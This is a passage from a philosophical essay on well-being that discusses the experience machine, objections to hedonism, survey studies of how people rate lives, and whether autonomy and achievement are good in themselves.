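3. So experience is not the only thing that affects well-being.

The second premise follows from the definition of the experience-only view, provided that the two women's experiences are the same. Some philosophers would deny that they are, because they hold that what an experience is about depends partly on things outside the head. On their view, playing the cello is a different experience from seeming to play it, even if nobody could tell the two apart from the inside. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this defence risky. If the world can change what a person's experience is about without the person being able to notice, it is hard to see why it could not also change the value of that person's life directly.

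The argument then depends on the first premise, which rests on a direct judgement about the two lives. Lin thinks this judgement gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that morality influences the judgement. Anna teaches her children and plays for her neighbours, while Bea does nothing for anyone, so we may be admiring Anna rather than thinking her better off. Nozick's result machine can test this, because it would produce in the world all the good that Bea would have done if her life had been real. Bea would then be as useful as Anna, yet Anna still seems to have something that Bea lacks.

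Shelly Kagan offers a case without a machine. A businessman dies content, believing that his family loved him and that his colleagues and community respected him. In one version he was right. In the other they all despised him and pretended otherwise for what they could get out of him. His days felt the same in both versions, and he ran the same company. Most people think the deceived man's life went worse for him, as Scanlon does about the man with false friends. Nozick asks us to think of our own children. Few parents would be satisfied with a happy life for a daughter if her friends laughed at her behind her back.

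We may be reacting to the cruelty of the people around the businessman. We can remove the cruelty by supposing that nobody deceives him. His family and colleagues are polite but feel nothing for him, and he mistakes their politeness for love. His life then seems less shocking, but still worse for him than the life he thought he had.

### Is reality just a free extra?

Rowland asked 81 online workers to make a comparison of this kind. He rewrote the story of Boris so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and stressed that the machine would never malfunction. Seventy-three people, about 90 per cent, said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that Boris would be safer or happier there.

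Buscicchi thinks the survey is badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives are equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland had already replied that people who saw no difference should have split roughly evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the seventy-three said in their explanation that it made no difference.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a more serious worry about Lin's comparison. If you are 95 per cent sure that only experience counts, you may still think there is a 5 per cent chance that reality is good for Boris in itself. In Rowland's story, Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality, so you should tell him to choose it even though you are nearly certain that it will do him no good. Advising him to choose reality is therefore compatible with being almost a hedonist.

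This is a good objection to reading much into the 90 per cent, but it is weaker against Lin's argument, which is about who is better off rather than which life to pick. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should say that Anna is probably no better off than Bea, but that is not most people's intuition. Most of Rowland's respondents also explained their answer by saying that reality matters in itself, which doesn't sound like uncertainty about hedonism. His survey doesn't measure how much they think it matters, because a slight preference would produce the same result as a strong one.

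### How people judge ordinary lives

Psychologists and philosophers have also asked people to rate lives more familiar than one in the experience machine. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) reports such ratings. Among the coauthors, Brian Leiter accepts Nozick's argument, John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur reject it, and Kevin Tobia is ambivalent.

Their first study asked 1,253 online participants to rate how well life had gone for a man called Richard, from 1 ("not well at all") to 7 ("very well"). Each participant read one description, in which Richard was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The researchers varied his happiness, his success or whether he had wanted that career, and tried to keep the other two constant. The average ratings were as follows.

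| What varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Going from low to high happiness raised the rating by 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 for success and 1.0 for getting the career he wanted. Happiness mattered most, but if the participants had been hedonists, the other two differences should have been zero. They thought the unsuccessful painter's life had gone less well than that of the equally happy painter who became famous, even though the unsuccessful painter was very happy, loved painting and did not care about recognition. Some participants may have assumed that a famous man would be happier, though the researchers repeatedly said how happy the painter was.

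A second study, with 1,128 participants, compared lives that had one good but lacked another. In one version of a story, Jenny enjoys teaching ballet in a small town but always wanted to be a star in Paris. In another, she is a star in Paris but is miserable. Across this and similar stories, people who were happy without getting what they wanted were rated 5.57 on average, compared with 3.71 for those who got what they wanted but were unhappy. Happy people without success were rated 5.02 on average, compared with 3.89 for unhappy people with it. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge they can't be sure that Jenny is as unhappy in Paris as she is unfulfilled in the small town, so the gaps don't measure exactly how much each good is worth.

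Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron tested the case of the deceived man directly. Participants rated the life of a cheerful, satisfied man, then rated it again after learning that his family and friends despised him. Other experiments combined good and bad circumstances with good and bad states of mind. In *Happiness and well-being* (2024), they report that judgements about whether a person was happy, was doing well or had a good life were all far more sensitive to how the person felt than to outer circumstances. Circumstances still had some effect, and they mattered more for "doing well" and "good life" than for "happy". About two thirds of participants applied "happy" without regard to outer circumstances.

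When people are asked whether someone has a "good life", a low rating may express moral disapproval. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2023), Kneer and Haybron found that most people are much less willing to say that someone has a good life if he is a bad person, but his character doesn't affect whether they think he is happy or well off.

These results suggest that most people think how a life feels is the largest part of how well it goes, but not all of it. That is a problem both for philosophers who treat Nozick's case as proof that pleasure is only a small part of a good life and for hedonists who hope that ordinary opinion supports their view.

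### Would we think this even if hedonism were true?

A hedonist can accept that most people judge Anna to be better off than Bea, but argue that they would judge this way even if hedonism were true. Crisp regards this as the hedonist's strongest reply. It builds on Sidgwick's point about artists, known as the paradox of hedonism, that we often get more pleasure when we are not aiming at it. People are therefore happier if they believe that music, friendship and achievement are worth having apart from pleasure. Parents who wanted only their children's pleasure would have reason to teach them these beliefs, and the children would grow up to think that Bea was missing something. If we would judge Anna to be better off whether or not hedonism is true, our judgement is weak evidence against it.

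In 2000, Matthew Silverstein defended a more ambitious version, which holds that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. Buscicchi observes that this version depends on a claim about human motivation, and that refusing the machine looks like an exception to it. Crisp's version depends only on the claim that caring about other things is good for our happiness.

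Even so, the reply could also undermine the hedonist's own evidence. Believing that pain is bad for us is extremely useful, and we would probably believe it whether or not it was true. If usefulness discredits the belief that achievement is good in itself, it should discredit this belief too. A hedonist might say that we know pain is bad directly, by feeling it, without relying on our upbringing. That is a real difference, but we learn from feeling pain only that pain is bad, and the hedonist also has to claim that nothing else is. This second claim conflicts with what we think about Anna and the businessman.

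The experience machine does not prove hedonism false, because people's judgements about imaginary lives can be mistaken. But hedonists have to reject most people's belief that a real life is better than an equally pleasant one in the machine. Bias may explain why people would refuse to plug in, but it explains their judgement in Lin's comparison much less well, because that comparison does not involve giving up a familiar life.

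### What the machine takes away

Even if Anna is better off than Bea, several things could explain why. Bea has no friends, is wrong about nearly everything that has happened to her, has never really played a note, and does not direct her life. Nozick added in 1989 that a person on the machine seems to make no choices, and that part of what we want is to choose freely, not just appear to. Since any of these lacks could make Bea's life worse, rejecting the machine does not show that autonomy is good in itself.

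We can separate some of them by changing the machine. Crisp mentions one that lets its users make genuine choices and meet one another in a shared virtual world. On this machine, Bea would decide for herself whether to practise the cello, and the sounds would depend on what she did.

| Life | Makes real choices | Has real friends | Knows her situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted machine | No | No | No |
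| Choice machine | Yes | No | No |
| Shared choice machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared choice machine, with users told the truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the first two lives feel the same and the second is better, that is some evidence that choosing is good for people in itself. As Crisp notes, many opponents of hedonism would still object to the choice machine, so they must think that more than choice is missing. The case of the deceived businessman supports this view, because he chose his career and made his own decisions, and his life still seems to have gone badly. One could answer that he was not fully autonomous, because his family controlled him by lying to him, but that answer does not work for the man who merely mistook politeness for love.

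Weijers unintentionally came close to testing the choice machine. In an earlier version of the Boris experiment, run in 2011, the story described people on the machine as still making autonomous decisions, while the later version said that it only felt as if they did. According to Weijers's notes, 75 of 124 students, about 60 per cent, chose the machine in the earlier version, compared with 54.5 per cent in the later one. One would expect a difference in this direction if people value real choice, but chance could easily produce a six-point gap in groups this small. The students also came from different years, and in both versions the machine offered so much extra pleasure that any effect of autonomy may have been hidden.

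The choice machine also raises the question of what it takes to run one's life successfully. A proof that a mathematician finds there is as good as one she might have found at a desk. A doctor who spends thirty years on the machine treating patients who do not exist makes thousands of hard decisions but cures nobody. Both chose their aims and worked for them, but only the mathematician achieved hers.

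## What it is to exercise autonomy successfully

To judge how much the doctor on the machine gained by making her own decisions, we have to say what counts as autonomy in a theory that values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four meanings of the word that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal of character, and a set of rights over one's own life.

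Leila, a hypothetical political prisoner in solitary confinement, is as capable of running her life as she ever was, but she has almost no chance to do it. When she gets out, the law gives her the right to live and work where she likes, but she has no money and nobody will hire her, so she still lacks the conditions for autonomy. A year later she has savings and several job offers, and she asks her brother to choose for her. She now has the capacity, the right and the conditions for autonomy, but she doesn't exercise it until she starts making such decisions herself.

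The right to autonomy mostly concerns what other people owe us. Many people think, for example, that a doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would clearly be best for the patient. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall sets this kind of respect aside to ask how autonomy makes a life go better for the person who lives it. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* contains an influential account of the autonomous life, also warned against identifying autonomy with a right against coercion. As Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously*, Raz thought that rights help make autonomy possible but that no short list of them is enough, because our options also depend on goods that only a whole society can provide. Davradou and Wood (2000) extend this view in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, arguing that Raz's theory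 justifies conserving the natural environment.

### What a self-directed life requires

Raz describes an autonomous person as part-author of her own life. He thinks she needs the right mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Hooker assumes, without defending it, a slightly different definition: a life contains autonomy to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has considered those judgements at least once. Together the two accounts give four requirements besides the right mental abilities. We can test each by considering someone who lacks it but meets all the others.

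To show that autonomy requires options, Raz imagined a man who falls into a pit and has to spend the rest of his life there. Suppose nobody pushed him and he has thought carefully about what he values. He can choose whether to eat now or later, or to scratch his ear, but no choice open to him would change the course of his life. Raz also imagined a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her choices are far from trivial, but they are all about staying alive, so she can't direct her life either.

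Options also have to be real. Wall describes someone who weighs what she takes to be several options and picks the best one, which is in fact her only one. She would have made the same choice if the others had been real, but Wall still expects her to judge, once she learns the truth, that her choice lacked something significant. He denies, however, that more options always mean more autonomy. Some options tempt people away from the plans they care about, as the Sirens' song tempted sailors in the *Odyssey*. And people often direct their lives by closing off options, for instance by getting married.

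A person can have plenty of options and still lack independence. Owen could enter any of a dozen careers, has thought hard about what matters to him, and chooses the law. He doesn't know that for years his father has paid his teachers and friends to praise lawyers and belittle everything else he liked. Owen seems to meet all three parts of Hooker's definition. Yet Hooker says that if Jack controls Jill's choices by controlling her value judgements, Jill lacks autonomy. To conclude this, he must either deny that planted judgements are really hers or add Raz's requirement of independence.

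Suppose Owen has a cousin whose teachers and friends influenced him in the same way, but only because they happened to love the law. Raz can say that the cousin was more autonomous, because Raz treats independence, which concerns the proper relations between people, as a separate condition. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, thinks that what causes a loss of control makes no difference to how well off someone is. He suggests that manipulation seems worse than bad luck because it is also wrong. This explanation fits the cousins well, since Owen's father certainly wronged him, but it is much less clear that Owen's life went worse than his cousin's. Independence may therefore matter more to what we owe people than to their well-being.

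### Values of one's own

A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes may have many options, be free from others' control and have reflected a great deal, but her choice to smoke still doesn't express her values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* uses such a case to explain Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin's hierarchical account, on which a desire is truly your own if you want to have it. The smoker wants a cigarette but doesn't want to want one, so she is not autonomous about smoking, though she may be autonomous about everything else.

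One problem for the hierarchical account is that a person can be wrong about which of her desires to disown. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses two of Nomy Arpaly's examples. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, is horrified, and wants never to act on her desire for women. A woman with severe anorexia proudly walks away from a piece of cake, feeling that she has mastered an impulse. On that account, both seem to be governing themselves, but it is at least as plausible that fear or illness is controlling them.

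The account also faces a regress. If Owen's father can plant a desire to be a lawyer, he can also plant the desire to have that desire. We could ask whether Owen approves of the second desire, but the same doubt would arise about his approval. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore look at how a person came to have her values. This gives the right answer about Owen. But outside influences shape everyone's values, so a historical account has to say which of them undermine autonomy and which are just part of growing up. The same question arises about preferences formed under hardship.

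Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, gives a different account of valuing. You value a thing if you have a lasting favourable attitude towards it, such as love or enjoyment, and you stably identify with that attitude. That is, you take the attitude to represent who you are and who you want to be, and you treat it as a reason for acting. So a diner's craving for ketchup is not one of her values, even if for a minute she wants ketchup more than anything else.

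Someone can also have settled values without having thought about them. A farmer, for example, may always have assumed that farming is the only decent way to live. Nobody pressed this view on him, he could easily have done something else, and he loves the work. On Hooker's definition he falls only slightly short of autonomy, because considering the assumption once would be enough. There are good reasons to keep the standard this low. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, and critics complain that demanding constant rational scrutiny turns the autonomous person into a cold calculator.

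Another dispute is about whether a person can autonomously give up autonomy. If any life that someone autonomously chooses is autonomous, the woman described earlier, who would gladly let her sister make all her decisions, would still have an autonomous life under that arrangement. Wall thinks of autonomy instead as a continuing pattern of making one's own decisions, so she would lose autonomy however freely she entered the arrangement. His view seems better for a theory of well-being, since otherwise one free decision at twenty could make sixty years of obedience count as self-direction.

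### What counts as success

A person exercises autonomy successfully only if she both governs her own life and achieves her aims. Raz distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from autonomy as an achievement, which means using that capacity to shape one's life. The doctor on the machine may have achieved autonomy in this sense, if her options were adequate and nobody manipulated her, but she did not achieve her aims.

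Most accounts that value success agree that trying is not enough. Raz holds that people's well-being depends largely on their success in worthwhile goals. As Intropi (2025) notes in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, Raz thinks such goals contribute to a person's well-being because they are that person's own. Biological needs are an exception, since he thinks meeting them benefits people even if they don't endorse it. Scanlon speaks of success in one's rational aims, the aims one has good reason to pursue. Raibley's ideal is a person who realises her own values. He uses "realise" broadly, so going fishing, looking after a friendship or keeping a promise can realise a value, as can reaching a target.

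In his 1986 book *Well-Being*, James Griffin treats autonomy and accomplishment as separate goods, alongside understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. For Griffin, being autonomous means making one's way through life by one's own judgment. He thinks this is worth having even for people who make a mess of their lives. A failed project can therefore still involve autonomy, though not accomplishment. Hooker also lists autonomy and significant achievement separately.

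Raibley requires that a person causally contribute to the success, but not that they be solely responsible for it. He imagines an American who wants the clearing of the Brazilian rainforest to stop but does nothing about it. If it stops, the man has not realised a value and his life is no better for it, whereas he would have realised one if he had raised money that helped to stop it. Raibley suggests that the benefit might also depend on how much of his activity the man devoted to the cause, or on how much difference he made. The requirement of a causal contribution explains why the recovery of Parfit's stranger did Parfit no good, and why Edna gains nothing from a plant that a nurse keeps replacing.

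In the 2010 paper, Raibley requires more than success. His ideal agent is also disposed to succeed, meaning she would probably have realised her values even if circumstances had been somewhat different. Two novelists might finish equally good books, one through steady habits and the other because an illness happened to keep her at her desk. On Raibley's view, the first is doing better, other things being equal. But he counts the disposition partly because it lets him treat health and good spirits, which help make it up, as good in themselves. Someone who already lists pleasure among the goods has less need to count the disposition. She can say that the second novelist achieved just as much, and that her fragile habits will be bad for her only if they lead to failure later.

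Philosophers also disagree about whether people must know that they have succeeded. On Raibley's 2013 theory, people benefit when they knowingly realise their values. Hooker thinks that a significant achievement can benefit someone who never finds out about it. Suppose a biologist posts the results that solve a problem she has worked on for twenty years, and dies that evening, convinced that she has failed. Hooker could say that her work made her life better, but on Raibley's theory it seems not to have done so. Requiring knowledge brings back part of the experience requirement, and anyone who thinks that the sleuth's undiscovered failure was bad for her should hesitate to require it.

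### Must the aim be worthwhile?

Raz's strongest claim is that autonomy "is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". He infers that taking away bad options, or discouraging people from choosing them, does not in itself reduce the value of their autonomy. As Raibley points out, Scanlon thinks the value of succeeding in an aim varies with how worthwhile the aim is, whereas Raibley himself thinks it varies with how important the aim is to the person.

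Consider again the man who counts blades of grass, and suppose that he has thought it over and finishes the lawn.

- For Raz, the man's autonomy has no value if the activity has none.
- For Scanlon, his success counts for little or nothing, because he had little or no reason to pursue it.
- Griffin's answer depends on whether the man would still want to count grass if he fully understood what he was doing and what else he could do. Griffin counts only informed desires, and ranks them by how a person would order them with a proper appreciation of their objects, not by how strongly they feel.
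- For Raibley, finishing is good for the man if he really identifies with the project, unless it damages the health and good spirits on which his other values depend.

*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that Raz is wrong to think that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of the good and that bad options don't matter. Wall thinks a person can realise autonomy even when she chooses something worthless, provided she believes it is worthwhile and her will is her own. Raz could agree that she is autonomous but deny that this benefits her.

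We can test Raz's denial by comparing the grass-counter with a man whose father makes him count grass. If they enjoy it equally, and the one who chose it seems even slightly better off, then choosing for oneself has some value even when the choice is poor. Pride in having chosen does not explain the difference, since we have supposed that they feel the same. Scanlon's graded view of success is easier to accept, because succeeding at something important seems clearly better for a person than succeeding at something trivial.

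### A shop that fails

Carla has a secure job at an insurance company and two good offers elsewhere, but for years she has wanted to run a bicycle repair shop. After thinking it over, she puts her savings into one. Nobody pushes her into it. She works hard and repairs the bicycles well, but a year of roadworks keeps customers away, and after three years she has to close the shop.

| Account | Carla's choice and effort | The failure of the shop |
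|---|---|---|
| Hooker | Good for her, as autonomy | Little or no significant achievement |
| Raz | She was part-author of her life, in pursuit of something good | A worthwhile goal of hers did not succeed |
| Scanlon | They add to her success only through the aims she achieved | A worthwhile aim did not succeed |
| Griffin | She lived by her own lights | Little or no accomplishment |
| Raibley | Good for her so far as she realised some of her values | Bad for her, in proportion to how much she cared |

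The entries in the last column depend on how we describe Carla's aim. She failed if she wanted a business that would last until she retired, but she succeeded for three years if she wanted to work with her hands and answer to no boss. Most people have several aims at once, some of them parts of others, and they often revise their aims afterwards to make a disappointment easier to bear. An account based on success therefore needs a way to decide which aims count and how much. Raibley counts them according to how strongly and stably the person identifies with them, but he admits that he has no full theory of how to weigh them.

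The accounts differ further if we change the story. In one version, the shop survives only because Carla's rich uncle secretly pays people to bring in bicycles that need no repair. She gets the lasting business she wanted, but most of its success is not her achievement. In another version, she sells copper bracelets, which she believes cure arthritis, and the shop thrives through her own skill and effort. Raz and Scanlon can deny that her success is worth much, because the bracelets help nobody. Griffin can say that she would not have wanted to sell them if she had been better informed. Raibley has to say something similar, since he holds that a person doesn't really value a thing if false beliefs are the main reason she cares about it. If Carla cared about curing people, she also failed to do that, and we can say so without asking whether the aim was worthwhile.

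### Goals that are not about one's own good

Raibley also describes a 29-year-old woman from a privileged family who values democratic reform in her country above everything else. She joins a protest, knowing that it will help bring about reform and that she will spend years in prison for taking part. Does she successfully exercise her autonomy, and does doing so benefit her?

The economist Amartya Sen would separate these questions. In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985, he distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all the goals and values she has reason to promote, including those unrelated to her own good. The protester's agency succeeds if reform comes, though her well-being may fall sharply. In Scanlon's example, a friend who helps someone become a labour organiser, at the cost of that person's comfort, supports her agency in this sense. Scanlon points out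 that Sen's wider work on justice was not meant to say what makes a life better for the person who lives it either.

Raibley thinks that achieving reform benefits the protester, to a degree that depends on how much she cares about it. He can still call her act a sacrifice, because prison may prevent her from realising many other values over her lifetime. He adds that even if the protest were the best choice for her overall, it could count as a sacrifice because she loses basic goods such as health and happiness. That may be right about her, but his view makes it harder to distinguish helping someone's cause from helping that person. If a stranger helps bring about reform while she is in prison, Sen can say that the stranger has advanced her goals but left her as badly off as before.

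Sen also uses "freedom" in a sense that requires no activity from the person who has it. Intropi reports Serena Olsaretti's explanation that a person's effective freedom grows when others do for her what she would have chosen. A city that removes lead from its drinking water increases its residents' freedom in this sense, even if they never hear about it. Wall imagines someone who always gets what she would have chosen, in every part of her life, but never controls whether she gets it. Her life may be very good, but she has exercised almost no autonomy in living it.

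### Does autonomy have an opposite?

The opposite of pleasure is pain, which is bad in itself. A person under anaesthetic lacks pleasure without being in pain. Mathison asks whether autonomy also has a bad counterpart. The obvious candidate is heteronomy, which means being controlled by something other than oneself. But losing autonomy just is becoming more heteronomous, so unlike pleasure and pain, the two have no neutral state between them.

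This leaves open how bad heteronomy is. If complete autonomy is good, complete heteronomy could be worth nothing, so the scale runs from 0 to 100, or it could be bad in itself, so the scale runs from, say, −50 to 50. Mathison looks for cases that would decide between these. One is John, whose parents force him to become a philosopher, and who is as happy as if he had chosen it. Another is the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who is happy in a town that, without his knowledge, is a television set. Mathison thinks Truman's life is well worth living, but recognises that this is compatible with both scales, since Truman's happiness might outweigh the badness of his heteronomy. Taking away all the other goods and bads doesn't help, because Mathison has no clear intuition about a life so empty.

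He tentatively concludes that lacking autonomy is only the absence of a good. He thinks slavery and indoctrination seem terrible mostly because of the suffering they cause and the wrong done to the victim. He admits that he has no answer to anyone who insists that heteronomy is also mildly bad in itself, but he thinks little depends on the question.

He is right about that for many decisions. Suppose a care home could raise a resident's autonomy from 20 to 80 per cent of the maximum. She would go from 20 to 80 points on the first scale and from −30 to 30 on the second, a gain of 60 either way. But the choice of scale matters when we ask whether a life is good or bad overall. A completely controlled life with 30 points of pleasure and nothing else would total 30 points on the first scale and −20 on the second. Mathison's reaction to Truman gives the first scale some support, but only because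 it is hard to believe that such a cheerful life contains anything very bad.

Achievement is different. Mathison argues that if achievement is good in itself, it has a counterpart that is bad in itself, and he calls the worst form of this counterpart bungling. Raibley also counts failing to realise one's values as directly bad, not just as a missed benefit. If they are right, the shop's failure could have made Carla's life worse than if she had never tried, even though her choice could not have harmed her just by being her own.

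## Whether autonomy is a benefit in itself

Carla put her savings into a repair shop that closed after three years. Did making that choice herself benefit her, apart from its results? People with more control over their lives are often happier, but this supports only the claim that autonomy is useful. To argue that autonomy is good in itself, philosophers have compared lives that differ in autonomy but not in its effects, or looked for a reason to count self-direction as part of a person's good.

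### Hooker's comparison

Hooker tests autonomy, like every other item on his list, by comparing two lives the same person could have, as similar as possible except that one contains more autonomy. If the more autonomous life is no better for that person, autonomy is not good in itself. If it is better, he looks for the best explanation of why.

Suppose there are two ways Hana's life could go, and she becomes a country vet in both. In the chosen life, she leaves school with several careers open to her, thinks about what matters to her, and picks veterinary medicine. Later she decides where to live and whom to marry. In the arranged life, her parents make these decisions. They turn down every other offer before she hears of it, and she goes along with their plans without considering whether she agrees. By luck, the plans suit her perfectly. She treats the same animals in the same town, has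 the same husband and friends, learns as much, and enjoys her days as much as in the chosen life.

Hooker thinks that the more autonomous of two such lives seems better, and many people will say the same about Hana. He notes that if more autonomy always brought more pleasure, knowledge, friendship or achievement, those goods could explain why the chosen life is better. But he argues that it doesn't always bring them, because people who run their own lives also miss chances for pleasure, ruin friendships and start projects that fail. So two lives can be equal in all the other goods and still differ in autonomy. Hooker concludes that if the more autonomous life still seems better, the best explanation is that autonomy is good in itself.

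His reply shows that such a pair of lives is possible, but not that we have managed to imagine one. Hooker counts important knowledge as a good, and he thinks self-knowledge matters more than knowledge of the general truths of physics. Someone who has thought hard about which career to pursue has probably learned more about herself than someone who never had to. To keep the two lives equal, we could add that Hana learns just as much about herself in the arranged life, perhaps through long talks with a friend. But those talks would probably lead her to consider her values, which is part of autonomy on Hooker's definition. The two lives would then differ mainly in the options open to her, a much smaller difference than the one we started with.

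Another complication is that Hana's parents hid things from her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that autonomy deserves respect, and some philosophers think it matters for that reason and not as a part of well-being. So when we prefer the chosen life, we may be objecting to how Hana's parents treated her. If she instead grew up in a remote valley where the only job was at the vet's, she would have just as few options, but nobody would have wronged her. The chosen life may still seem better for her than life in the valley, but the judgement is less firm.

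### Can we hold pleasure fixed?

A hedonist will suspect that expected differences in pleasure still influence our comparison, however carefully we describe the two lives. People whose parents pick their careers often come to resent it, and we may go on expecting that resentment even when we are told to suppose that both lives feel the same. Many people who judged the experience machine similarly ignored or changed parts of the story.

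One remedy is to imagine that Hana has died at eighty after living the arranged life, and that her diaries record no regret. She can no longer come to resent her parents, so fear that she will should not affect our judgement. Another is to make the arranged life slightly more pleasant, say by one extra enjoyable evening a year. If we still prefer the chosen life, we can't be comparing only the amounts of pleasure described. A hedonist could answer that we are still imagining some hidden frustration, and that one evening a year is too little to outweigh it. We could add more evenings to rule this out, but then some people who value autonomy will also switch to the arranged life, because they think the added pleasure is worth more than the lost autonomy.

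Hooker uses the same test to show that pleasure is good in itself. He points out that extra pleasure can come from a trivial achievement, a false belief or the satisfaction of a bodily urge, so it is easy to add pleasure to a life without adding anything else of value. It is harder to add only autonomy to Hana's life, because giving her more of it also changes what she does, what she learns and how other people treat her. The comparison is therefore some evidence that autonomy is good in itself, but weaker evidence than the test gives for pleasure.

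### The sympathy test

Hooker also has a test based on sympathy. It makes sense to feel sorry for someone because her life lacks something only if we think her life is worse for her without it. So if we feel sorry for people because they lack autonomy, we must believe, perhaps without noticing, that the lack is bad for them. Hooker thinks we do feel sorry for such people, unless they have more of some other good to make up for it.

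Hooker uses the test mainly to ask whether living a morally good life is good in itself for the person who lives it. We don't seem to feel sorry for bad people because they are bad, so he tentatively infers that we don't really believe moral goodness is good in itself for the person who has it. He admits that the test is limited, because something else may prevent sympathy, such as the thought that the person deserves a worse life. But he replies that blame doesn't always prevent sympathy, since we can blame people we love, or ourselves, and still feel sympathy.

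This limit doesn't affect the result for autonomy, because we do feel sympathy for people who lack it. But we can't easily tell what the sympathy is for. We feel sorry for a prisoner, or for a woman whose husband controls all her money, but both probably suffer as well. Many people pity Truman even though he is cheerful, but he is also wrong about everyone he loves. Hana in the valley is happy and nobody deceives her, and it is much less obvious that we should feel sorry for her.

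The test also shows only what we believe. If we had been raised to overvalue autonomy, we would feel just as sorry for people who lack it.

### Is autonomy just a kind of achievement?

Someone might accept that Hana's chosen life is better but say that achievement explains why. Hooker agrees with the philosopher Thomas Hurka that achievements are more significant when they are extended and difficult. Working out what to do with your life can take years and be very hard. So perhaps autonomy is good only because running your own life well is an achievement.

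The man who counts blades of grass is a problem for this view. If he seems slightly better off than a man whose father makes him count grass, achievement is unlikely to be the reason, because neither has achieved anything significant.

Hooker replies differently when he defends friendship against the same objection. He grants that friendship can be an achievement, as it is for Frieda, who has stayed friends for decades with the moody, self-deluded Markus. But he thinks that the more you have of one kind of good, the less you gain from another instance of it. If friendship were only a kind of achievement, a first friend would do little for someone who had already achieved a great deal. In fact, a first friend would benefit her enormously, so friendship must be a separate good.

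The argument also applies to autonomy. Suppose a pianist's first great success adds 10 points to her well-being and each later success adds half as much as the one before. After ten successes, an eleventh would add only about 0.01 points. Throughout, her manager has chosen her concerts, her home and her friends. At fifty she begins to decide these things for herself. If deciding for herself were only one more achievement, it would do her almost no good, yet it seems to be a large gain.

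Some of that gain is surely the enjoyment of her new freedom. To test autonomy alone, we have to suppose that she is no happier after fifty than before, which makes it less obvious that she has gained so much. The example is therefore stronger evidence that autonomy is not just a kind of achievement than that it is good apart from pleasure.

### Mill on individuality

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being". He means, roughly, developing your own character and following your own plan of life instead of custom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who counts autonomy as part of well-being can value it and still judge acts by their consequences.

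Several of Mill's arguments in the chapter are about usefulness, and a hedonist can accept them. He observes that people can't get shoes to fit unless they have them made to measure or can choose from a whole warehouse, and that people's characters differ at least as much as their feet. A person who makes her own plan is therefore more likely to end up with a life that suits her, and others can learn from how her plan turns out.

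Mill also argues that choosing exercises our faculties. A man who plans his own life has to observe, predict, gather evidence, decide, and then stick to his decision, while one who lets others plan it needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill grants that others might guide the imitator onto a good path and keep him out of harm's way, but he asks what such a man is worth as a human being. Mill is therefore claiming more than that choosing is useful, but being worth more as a human being is not obviously the same as being better off. Korva became a better person when she gave up meat, and Mill's planner might likewise be more admirable than the imitator without being better off.

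It is not clear how individuality can be an element of well-being if Mill was a hedonist. He writes in *Utilitarianism* that "there is in reality nothing desired except happiness" (quoted in Reichlin, 2025, *The Desirability of the Good*), and by happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. But he also says in *Utilitarianism* that people can come to want things such as music and virtue for their own sake, and that these things then become parts of their happiness. Individuality could be part of someone's happiness in this way. Mill could also count the pleasures of making one's own plans among the higher pleasures, so that no amount of comfort would make up for their loss.

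On both readings, running your own life does you good only if you enjoy it. Some readers may think that the woman who would gladly let her sister decide everything loses something, however happy she is. They can use Mill's argument about our faculties, but they have to give up his hedonism.

Mill may also have put too much weight on deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sarah Buss's point that acting on a whim can express our deepest concerns better than an action we have examined carefully. If so, more reflection may not always make a life more autonomous.

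Another question in the encyclopedia is why autonomy should be valuable in itself when a person uses it to harm herself or make a rash choice. One answer is that a thing can be good in itself even if its bad effects outweigh that good. Hedonists say this about the pleasure of getting drunk, which is good in itself even if the hangover is worse. In the same way, Carla's decision could have been good for her because it was her own, and still have left her worse off overall.

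### Choice and agency

In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Hurka tries to explain why choosing would be good in itself. He argues that choosing among options realises more of a person's agency, her power to make things happen through her own intentions. Someone who picks one option out of ten is responsible for taking it and for rejecting the other nine, while someone with only that option can be responsible only for taking it. The person with ten options therefore decides more of what happens, even if both do the same thing. In the chosen life, Hana makes it true that she is a vet and that she is not a teacher or an engineer, whereas her parents settle all of this in the arranged life.

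Hurka's view seems to imply that more options are always better, even if the added ones are worthless. Suppose someone also offers Hana a job that no sensible person would take. She has one more option to reject, but hardly any more control over her life. Hurka's defenders could reply that only options a sensible person might choose should count.

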